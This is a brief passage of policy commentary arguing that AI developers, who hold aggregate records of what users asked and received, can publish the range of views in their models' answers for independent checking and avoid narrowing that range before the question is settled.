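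Institutions can't protect a good if they can't see it declining. The developer holds the records of what millions of people asked and received, and Anthropic points out that it can see patterns that individual conversations don't reveal. Even a developer that leaves the choice of target to others can publish the range of views in its answers and let independent researchers check the figures. It can also avoid narrowing that range until the choice is settled.
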